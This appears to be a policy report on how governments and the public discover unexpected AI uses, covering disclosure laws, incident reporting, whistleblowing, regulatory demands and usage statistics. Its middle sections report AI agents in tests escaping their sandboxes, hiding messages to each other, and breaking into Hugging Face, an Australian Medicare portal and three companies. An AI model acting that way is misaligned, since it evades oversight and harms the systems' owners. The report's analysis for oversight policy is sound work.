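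The rules don't apply to companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In the 2027 example, they wouldn't cover the internal work in January and February. They probably wouldn't cover the insurers in April either, if only the insurers' own staff used the model. The developer would have to file before the June release.

The Chinese system also lets officials hold up a service, and applicants have to show that it will avoid politically forbidden content. This gives companies good reason to describe their services as blandly as possible. Another government could keep a similar record without requiring approval, by having companies file a short notice of each new service and its purpose. Companies would then have less reason to be vague, though they would still worry about rivals reading the notice.

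Securities law bases disclosure on what investors need to know. Public companies in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to CNA. They must also describe their business, finances and main risks. Outsiders learned from such disclosures where Anthropic's revenue comes from and roughly how much of its compute goes to research, information that none of the AI laws would have made public.

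But a use can matter a great deal to the public and very little to investors. If a developer the size of Anthropic earned $20 million a year from insurers that use its model to refuse claims, this would be less than 0.1% of its revenue. Losing that income would barely affect investors, but the use might leave thousands of claimants worse off. Conversely, a company may have to disclose a failure that is expensive but harmless. Private companies generally don't have to disclose this information to the public, so it may come out only when a developer decides to sell shares.

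### What the authorities have received so far

Little of this information is public, partly because all three states exempt incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use from public records requests. California must publish an annual overview of incidents starting on 1 January 2027, and New York starting a year later. Illinois must publish its first by January 2029. The overviews will combine the reports and omit the companies' names. California's doesn't have to cover the summaries of risk from internal use.

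California's first overview may have little in it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that, as of late November 2026, no case of an AI agent escaping its limits and hacking other systems had clearly met the states' definition of an incident. An overview that shows no incidents would not be evidence that nothing happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, and the company may have had nothing to report to California under a definition focused on deaths and catastrophes.

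OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the company was legally obliged to report it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the break-in arguably involved none of these. The Commission's non-binding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches. This is only one case, but it suggests that even a poor report can be useful, because officials can learn from it where to start asking questions.

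Reports also have to reach the officials who could use them. California's law expressly lets Cal OES and the attorney general share incident reports with other state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention sharing the summaries of internal use. It also limits access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's office may share both incident reports and summaries. The office is part of the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, so if a developer there did mention its ten insurance customers, their regulator would be in the same department.

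## How unexpected uses come to light afterwards

When the law doesn't require a report, officials often learn of an unexpected use only after the fact, when an accident exposes it, someone who knows about it talks, or an agency demands the company's records. All three have given governments information about AI companies that early access and reporting laws did not, though sometimes months late.

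### Agents that broke out of their tests

Between May and July 2026, AI agents from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems. The agents were being tested, not used by customers, and nobody had asked them to break into real systems.

#### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. Some agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

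The main intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. Hugging Face stopped it, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face and law enforcement therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI did, but they needed OpenAI to tell them whose model it was.

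OpenAI had missed earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff repaired the affected system and resumed the tests, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the intrusion began and nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw something wrong.

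Outsiders also learned from the break-in about an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage.

#### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal evaluation. When a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

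After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

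Services Australia therefore got the email 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to record the incident, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. A law with a 72-hour deadline could have brought the notice forward by 26 days or more, but it could not have made OpenAI find the break-in sooner. The government was responsible for a further nine days of delay, most of which a well-known contact point for AI incidents might have prevented.

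OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In July, however, the company had published preliminary findings about Hugging Face within two days of the first alert. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared what it knew before finishing its investigation.

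Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. The government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing law was adequate. The government would also investigate why its own systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The case has strengthened the government's argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

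#### Gemini

In May, the security firm Irregular was testing Google's Gemini on a simulated company that happened to share its name with a real one. Irregular had left the internet connection open by mistake, and Gemini entered the systems of three real companies. Google said that in each case the model stopped once it identified the target as real.

Irregular told Google about the incidents at the end of July. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) points out that Google was by then one of the few large developers that had not disclosed a lapse of this kind. Google said it had informed the three businesses and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini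 breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, but press accounts don't give the date it did so.

Google argued that the incidents did not need public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its software. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty has invited people to look for flaws, and these three companies had not. Google's stronger point is that its model stopped, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued in a similar test after suspecting that its target was real. But that difference is useful evidence about how models behave, which the public would not have had if Google had stayed silent.

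#### Comparing the delays

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From 11 July | 19 June | May |
| Developer learned | 19 July | By 12 August | End of July |
| A government learned | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; by 21 July, from OpenAI | 10 September | Date not published |
| Public learned | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September | 18 September |
| From break-in to developer | 8 days | Up to 54 days | About 2 to 3 months |
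| From developer to public | 2 days | At least 43 days | About 7 weeks |

The Hugging Face case moved fastest at every stage, probably because the company had noticed the attack and announced it. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role quiet for long while law enforcement was looking for the culprit. Services Australia, by contrast, had noticed nothing. When the victim doesn't know, how quickly the use comes to light depends on how soon the developer checks its own records and what it then decides to do.

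Bringing the Gemini incident to light also depended on a contractor, Irregular, which ran the test. A law whose reporting period begins when the developer learns of an incident would therefore have applied only from the end of July. Irregular was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which suggests that reporting rules should cover testing firms as well.

### Why no US state clearly required a report

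California's was the only one of the three state laws in force that summer. Most kinds of incident that must be reported under it involve death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and these break-ins caused none. The only remaining rule that could apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

The Hugging Face case comes closest. The agents evaded the controls meant to isolate them, and a state lawyer could argue that hiding their messages in ordinary files was deceptive. OpenAI could reply that breaking out of an environment is not deception, and that agents looking for test answers did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The Gemini case is easier, because Irregular had left the connection open and the model had no barrier to get around. The Medicare agent got past an Australian website's controls, not OpenAI's.

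Other American laws also fit these cases poorly. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal information leaks, according to CNA, but most of the reported break-ins exposed none. The federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, but Fischer and Presta think there is no clear culprit when an AI system acts by itself. CNA suggests that prosecutors could instead argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. That argument seems more likely to succeed against a developer that ignores repeated warnings than against one surprised for the first time.

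### The EU AI Office's inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic both contacted European officials before their announcements in July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had found three break-ins of its own when it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs. The AI Office found the information the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

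The AI Office first used this power on 29 August, less than a month after acquiring it. A request must state its legal basis, purpose, the information required and a deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test the model, and it can interview staff during an investigation.

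The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. An accident in a test has led officials to ask about use, which they might otherwise not have done for years. But a company could describe its monitoring system in full without saying what customers do with the model.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official argued the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as it did with Hugging Face. Companies may well challenge that reading in court, since whether the Act applied would depend on whether a test went wrong.

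The Commission has a narrower argument against OpenAI, which is that at least one of the models involved had already been released. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had put on general sale on 9 July, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data to a public page. OpenAI could still say that it was testing that version without the usual safeguards.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Five months after the break-in, the office had not publicly found that either company had broken the law.

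### Employees, outside researchers and journalists

Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July, although they were only allowed to read it. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). They published their findings on 4 September, 64 days after the activity ended. By 7 September the Commission had received a report from OpenAI, but the Commission's spokesman would not say when.

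Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had found the problem, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The researchers could investigate without anyone's permission because the agents had left their messages on a public website. If the agents had used a company's private server, only that company or OpenAI could have discovered them.

#### Meta's rules for chatbots

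Leaked documents can reveal uses of AI that accidents would not. In August 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described more than 200 pages of internal Meta rules on how the company's chatbots could behave. The rules, which Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed the chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children and to give false medical information. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them.

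Anyone could have opened an account and got a chatbot to produce such a conversation, but they would not have known whether the model had malfunctioned or was following instructions. The document showed that it was following instructions, and that the company had chosen to use its model this way. In the break-ins of 2026, by contrast, agents did things that no one at the companies had chosen.

The next day Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation and asked Meta for records, including earlier drafts of the rules. Before the end of August, 44 state attorneys general had written to Meta and other AI companies about the safety of children. On 11 September, four weeks after the article, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. The Reuters article wasn't the only reason for these actions,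 since parents had already sued chatbot companies over harm to their children, but it gave officials a specific document to ask for.

#### What whistleblower law protects

Journalists depend on sources who can lose their jobs for sharing what they know. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. People who had signed would have been poor sources for regulators as well as journalists. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report.

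California's AI safety law forbids frontier developers to silence or punish employees who report a danger, if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally.

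Suppose three people know that insurers use the contradiction-finding model to refuse valid claims. A saleswoman at the developer arranged the contracts, a contractor labelled old claims to train the model, and a claims handler at an insurer sees the results every day. The California provision protects none of them, because the saleswoman doesn't work on critical safety incidents, the contractor is not an employee, and the claims handler works for a different company. Refused claims are not a catastrophic risk either. California's general whistleblower law might protect the saleswoman if she told an agency about conduct she reasonably believed to be illegal, but not if the use was merely surprising or unfair.

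The California provision doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. An employee who had given Meta's rules to Reuters could not have relied on it, even if the rules had concerned a catastrophe.

European law protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, when they report breaches of EU law they learned about through work. Since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. The law protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. The Commission has also launched a tool that lets staff report in confidence, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But European law, too, is designed for reports of breaches, so an employee who reports a lawful use that the government has not anticipated may have no protection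 anywhere.

Outside researchers don't work for the AI company, so it can't retaliate against them as their employer. But they may breach its terms of service, and whistleblower laws don't protect them if they do.

### What officials can demand

Government agencies can use official demands to obtain records that companies would not publish and employees could not safely copy. The FTC can make such a demand in two main ways.

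In September 2025, as part of a study, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report in writing how they make money from users' attention, how they approve chatbot characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. These questions come close to covering how a company chooses a use. The agency can require such reports from companies it doesn't suspect of breaking the law, but the studies can be slow. The FTC began a study of social media companies in December 2020 and reported in September 2024, while one on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took about a year. A study of ten or more companies also needs clearance from the White House budget office, a requirement that discourages the agency from surveying a whole industry.

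The FTC can also subpoena documents and testimony when it investigates a possible violation. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The FTC's legal basis is the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CNA's examples are a company that conceals known security weaknesses and one that makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. A deception case is easiest to bring when the FTC can compare a public promise with internal records. A developer that promises little is therefore harder to accuse of deception, so this enforcement could lead companies to make vaguer public statements.

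#### The British data protection regulator

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office spent two years reviewing the largest developers of general-purpose models. It chose 11 of them based on their share of the British market, how likely they were to break the rules and how risky their training data was. It paused its work with xAI after opening a formal investigation into Grok. The other ten, including Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, made or promised changes, such as clearer information for the public and better ways for people to exercise their rights over their data.

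In October 2026 the ICO confirmed that it was also asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI about tests of agents. It wanted to know what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place when the incidents happened. The ICO can compel companies to supply information, inspect how they handle personal data and call people for interview, although its announcement refers only to "enquiries".

The ICO selected companies in advance for the two-year review and kept talking to them, so the review didn't depend on an accident or a leak, but the inquiries about agents followed public reports. Continuous supervision is probably the better way to find a use that nobody has complained about, but the ICO can supervise only the handling of personal data. It would normally have no reason to ask about a model that handled a factory's maintenance records or a company's share trading.

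#### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Several of them have promised to investigate technology companies. The topics they plan to examine include AI developers' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. House leaders have not decided whether to create a special AI committee, which some incoming committee chairs oppose because it could take work from them.

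A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses about almost any subject Congress could pass laws on, so it can ask about lawful uses that the FTC couldn't pursue. It can also question the agencies that buy AI about how they use it. But enforcing a subpoena is slow. Criminal contempt charges depend on the Justice Department, which may not want to prosecute officials of its own administration, and a civil lawsuit can take longer than a model stays in use.

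Legislatures can uncover such details, as Australia's parliament has shown. The emails and texts about the Medicare breach became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. OpenAI's delay was already known, but the documents showed that the message had taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

#### Why a demand usually needs a clue

| Power | What it can compel | What usually comes first |
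|---|---|---|
| FTC study | Written reports on business practices | A topic and a short list of companies |
| FTC investigation | Documents and testimony | A possible unfair or deceptive practice |
| ICO | Information, inspections and interviews | A link to personal data |
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to models | A duty under the AI Act |
| Congressional committee | Documents and witnesses | A subject for legislation and a majority willing to pursue it |

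Some of these bodies can act without evidence of wrongdoing, but all of them have to decide whom to ask and about what. A company can fight a demand for "all records about how anyone uses your models" as too broad, and if it complied, officials would receive far more records than they could review. A demand for Meta's chatbot rules that gives the document's title and the dates of its drafts is hard to evade, but officials could be that precise only after someone leaked the document.

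Regulators could partly make up for the missing clue by asking narrower questions. An insurance regulator can ask every insurer it supervises which software helped decide claims last year and how many refusals followed, even without knowing that the contradiction-finding model exists. This would work even if the developer did not know about the use, but only in industries where a regulator already supervises the developer's customers.

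### Whether companies should report more incidents

Several proposals would make discovery less dependent on luck. METR has urged companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder. A federal bill would require attempts to evade human oversight to be reported before they cause harm. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and add disclosure rules for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. OpenAI complained that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, PYMNTS reports. In September it published its own reporting framework, along with six previously undisclosed incidents.

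These proposals would have improved the handling of the break-ins, but they would not have revealed Meta's chatbot rules, because a chatbot that follows its instructions does not count as an incident.

One objection is that officials would receive more reports than they could read. OpenAI searched billions of runs. If an automatic check wrongly flagged one run in a million, two billion runs would produce 2,000 false alarms at a single company. The AI Office has just over 40 people in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and was adding 38 staff in the summer to monitor AI companies. If companies sent everything, the office would need AI to sort the reports and would probably still miss some important ones.

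The trigger for reporting should be narrower than "any misbehaviour" but broader than "death or catastrophe". A rule could require a prompt report whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission. The Hugging Face and Medicare portal cases, Anthropic's three cases and Gemini's three would have produced eight reports. In its review, OpenAI also found a few cases in which models used other people's exposed login details. Several times as many reports would still be manageable, and companies could summarise lesser incidents every few months.

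Liability is a more serious concern. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered information and now face possible formal proceedings in Brussels, along with FTC subpoenas. Google waited for a journalist's call, and Bloomberg doesn't list it among the targets of the planned EU proceedings. Its incidents may have been milder, but other companies could easily conclude that silence is safer. The Commission's reporting template says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but that helps little if the report becomes the main evidence in a case.

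A narrow safe harbour like the one discussed earlier would reduce this fear. The law could also penalise late reports much more heavily than early ones. OpenAI would then have had a strong reason to call the Australian government in August, even with an incomplete account.

Reports could also expose unrepaired flaws in the victim's and developer's systems to attackers. But OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident suggests that disclosure can come in stages. Its first statement, on 21 July, outlined what had happened. The full technical report followed on 26 August, after the company had strengthened its defences. Governments and victims could get the technical details at once, and the public after repairs.

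For that to work, governments need a secure place to receive the details and someone on duty to read them. When OpenAI emailed Services Australia to describe how its agent had got into a government server, the email sat unread for a day and a half in an inbox meant for tips from the public.

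## What usage data show and leave out

Accidents, leaks and official demands usually expose one use at a time, while a developer's logs cover the everyday requests of millions of people. With a general product such as a chatbot, the company often discovers the uses in those logs rather than choosing them in advance.

In a June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. At weekends, use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shifted towards AI agents, quantitative trading and games.

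Uses also change after a release in ways that differ by country. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that after the company launched a new image generator in April, multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide, but to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Use is also growing in some fields that officials regulate. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing tasks at work. A health ministry could have learned of that trend from the published data without asking the company.

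### Counting conversations without reading them

Companies say that their researchers don't read the conversations they study. Instead, they use models to do the reading, in a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The company draws a random sample of conversations.
2. A model summarises each one, or answers set questions about it, such as whether it was for work.
3. Software removes names and other identifying details. Some companies do this first.
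4. A program groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model gives each group a name, such as "checking insurance documents".
5. The company counts the conversations in each group and merges or drops groups too small to publish safely.

Anthropic groups requests in this way and also has Claude answer set questions. OpenAI uses a fixed list of categories for its public data and publishes the instructions it gives the model. For example, the instructions for deciding whether a message is for work include two samples: a request to rewrite an HR complaint, which counts as work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples, which does not.

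Grouping usage data by similarity can reveal new uses that nobody had thought to list, while sorting the data into fixed categories puts them in the nearest category or under "other".

### Where errors enter

The sample in OpenAI (2026) excludes users who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of letting the company train on their data. People who opt out may well have more sensitive uses, but the published usage shares can't show whether they do.

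The model also mislabels some conversations, and for a rare use the wrong labels can outnumber the right ones. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 conversations are about refusing insurance claims. The model recognises 90 of them but also wrongly flags 999 (1%) of the other 99,900. The company would count 1,089 conversations, almost eleven times the true number, and 92% of those would be about something else. The same error rate would only slightly distort the count for a use that made up a fifth of all conversations.

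Summaries lose detail. The summary "Compares a claimant's statements with medical records" could describe an insurer looking for a reason to refuse a claim or a lawyer preparing the claimant's appeal. Their conversations would end up in the same group.

The privacy protections add errors of their own. OpenAI adds random noise to its counts to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published figures reveal very little about any single message. In the first version of its data, described in a technical guide by OpenAI, one message could affect up to 21 sets of statistics, and could change a count in each by at most 1.5. Its largest combined effect was therefore

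√(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87,

and OpenAI set the noise high enough to mask a change of that size. Noise that moves a count by five messages makes no difference to a category of 20,000, but it can double or erase a category of five. OpenAI also merges rare work activities into an "Other" category. These measures protect people by hiding small groups, so they also hide new uses while few people have taken them up.

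### The latest figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's June report is the latest in its Economic Index, a series on Claude's role in the economy. OpenAI's equivalent is Signals, and *Signals individual data* (2026) presents its 26 October release. The September shares below come from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI Signals |
|---|---|---|
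| Period | Spring 2026 | July 2024 to September 2026; shares are for September |
| Sample | Continuous; main text gives no total | 1 million messages a month |
| Unit | Conversation | Message |
| Products behind these shares | Claude chat and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks | Individual ChatGPT accounts; no business accounts or Codex, the programming tool |
| Categories | More than 30 kinds of output | Seven broad topics |
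| Largest categories | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% | Practical guidance 28.1%, writing 21.4%, seeking information 20.2% |
| Work or personal | Personal use about 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends | Work 32.2% |

The two companies' usage data differ most on programming. Coding help makes up 4.6% of ChatGPT requests (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026, according to The Decoder, citing Anthropic's previous report.

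Part of the gap comes from the products each company counts. OpenAI says its figures probably under-represent business and technical uses, because they omit Codex and business accounts. In its separate data on businesses, almost half the messages from software and data science teams were about coding. The companies' customers also differ. About 30% of the Claude users who answered an Anthropic survey worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

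Some of the remaining differences come from definitions. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of the outputs in Anthropic's June report, half the share that The Decoder gives for coding in February. People's habits may have changed, but the June figure is also based on what Claude produced, so a conversation in which it explained a programming error would probably count as an explanation, not as code. Anthropic also separates coursework from work and personal use, whereas OpenAI asks only whether a message is for work, so most homework falls in the same category as recipes and holiday plans.

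#### Messages and conversations

Even two OpenAI studies that used the same instructions to classify messages give different figures. For June 2025, Signals puts seeking information at 18.3% of messages, while an earlier paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers put it at 24%. OpenAI has not explained the difference. One possible reason is that the earlier paper sampled only one message from each conversation, which gives short conversations more weight. Suppose that 24 of every 100 conversations seek information and average three messages each, while the other 76 average 4.2. Sampling one message from each conversation would put information-seeking at 24%, but it would make up only 72 of about 391 messages, or 18.4%.

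The choice of denominator can change a headline figure even more. Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of more than 800,000 work messages from American users. Of the messages about occupation-specific tasks, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's. Most messages were about generic tasks, such as writing emails, so those 43.5% made up 16.8% of the whole sample.

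Officials can most safely use these series by following one of them over time and noting the version of the data, since OpenAI revises earlier months with each update. The levels are weak evidence of which company's model matters more in a given field.

Frequency of use is also a poor guide to importance. Managers made up 23% of the people in Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of scientific research that examined 207,049 sessions. Data analysis was the most common use, at 33.7% of Claude sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

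### Asking businesses directly

An official survey can cover every developer's models, including open-weight models that a firm runs on its own computers. A 2026 supplement on AI to the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked firms which business functions they use AI in, according to TechInformed.

The share of firms counted as using AI depends heavily on the survey question. Suppose that, of 1,000 firms, 80 have used AI in the past two weeks to make what they sell, such as a translation agency that drafts with a model. Another 120 have used it in that time only for office work, and 60 more last used it three months ago. A question about using AI to make products or services in the past two weeks would give 8%, a question about any use in that time would give 20%, and a question about any use in the past six months would give 26%.

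| Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Did you use AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks? | 8% |
| Did you use AI in any business function in the past two weeks? | 20% |
| Did you use AI in any business function in the past six months? | 26% |
| What share of workers are at firms that did so in the past six months, if those firms are larger than average? | Perhaps 50% |

A minister could accurately quote any of these figures as the rate of AI adoption. Managers also may not know that their staff use a chatbot, or that software they bought has a model inside it. And an insurer that uses a model to help refuse claims would tick "customer service" or "operations" on a survey, so an insurance regulator would learn little from its answer.

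### Traces in government documents

Outsiders can sometimes infer a hidden activity from public data. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out that lithium was the fusion fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites his work as a precedent for its pilot study, which looks for AI-written text in documents that governments publish.

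The researchers collected 3,068 documents from 2021, 2024, 2025 and early 2026, drawn from four American and six Chinese sources. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified each document passage by passage and estimated the share written by AI. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the estimated share was close to zero for every source. By 2026 it averaged 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones, and four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing.

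| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share flagged as AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 100 | 13% (7–19%) |
| Chinese science ministry | 42 | 11% (2–21%) |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% (4–17%) |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% (0–20%) |
| US *Federal Register*, documents mentioning AI | 86 | No signal |
| White House science office | 5 | No signal |

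In China, signs of AI use were strongest close to policymaking, while in the United States they appeared mainly in essays and publicity. This contrast is based on very few American documents. A single article written entirely by AI would be enough to produce DARPA's 8%. If the White House science office used AI for a tenth of its documents, there would still be a 59% chance that none of the five examined involved AI.

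The 2021 documents provide the main check on false positives, because almost any text the detector flagged in them must have been written by a person. The results are reassuring, but they cover only prose from 2021. If officials have since picked up phrases from the AI text they read, the detector could flag their own writing as AI-generated. There is also little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese, and its maker helped fund the study. The detector may also miss AI text that a writer has reworded.

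A trace of AI writing shows only that someone probably had help with the text. An agency could use a model to choose which companies to inspect and leave no trace because its staff wrote the letters themselves. But even a weak signal from an army journal is useful, because the Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt from the requirement that American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest using these traces to decide which agencies to examine more closely through interviews or procurement records.

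### Uses that stay invisible

Developers often cannot tell what a business customer's request is for. A developer may see an insurer's documents, for example, but not what happens to the claim. Some customers also have contracts under which the developer does not keep their requests, so it cannot sample them later.

Agents also make users' purposes harder to see. In Anthropic's data, a typical chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session that does so has one human instruction. That instruction may be the only evidence of what the person wanted. Anthropic also expects AI systems to interact with each other more, perhaps in ways that people and simple classifiers can't interpret.

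When someone uses an open-weight model privately, the developer has no record of it, so outsiders have to rely on evidence from the user. For example, Atkinson and O'Bryan cite research that found procurement records in which China's military asked suppliers for tools based on DeepSeek's models. A criminal group or private company that downloads a model doesn't have to publish such requests.

Rare uses can disappear even when the developer has complete records. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 100,000 involves a serious and unexpected use, and the company takes a random sample of 100,000. The chance of seeing none is

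(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

A company that studies a random sample of 100,000 conversations can easily miss a rare use of its model. If a use occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, the company has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it, even though it would occur about 10,000 times a month if people held a billion conversations. A sample of 300,000 would cut that chance to about 5%. A sample of a million would contain about ten such conversations on average and would almost certainly include at least one.

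Even in a larger sample, ten conversations in a million are unlikely to get their own category. They might fall below the minimum group size, or a model might label them "document analysis". To find them, the company would have to search its logs for that particular use, so someone would have to think of it first. Uncommon uses are also a growing share of the total. Across 74 countries, the ten most common work activities fell from 56.0% of ChatGPT's classified work messages in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

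### Regular access for statistical agencies

Companies now choose which accounts to cover, which categories to use and when to publish, and they can stop publishing at any time. Many publish very little, as their low transparency scores on usage data show. When OpenAI introduced Signals, it described credible measurement of AI as part of public infrastructure. Governments could take that idea further by giving their statistical agencies regular access to usage data, much as those agencies already collect figures on prices and employment.

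The agency could write one set of classification instructions, have every large developer run them on its own servers, and collect the counts, so it would not need to receive any conversations. Shared instructions would remove many of the differences in definition between Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures. The agency could also check a small sample of labels under supervision, and combine the counts for business customers with its own records of each firm's industry.

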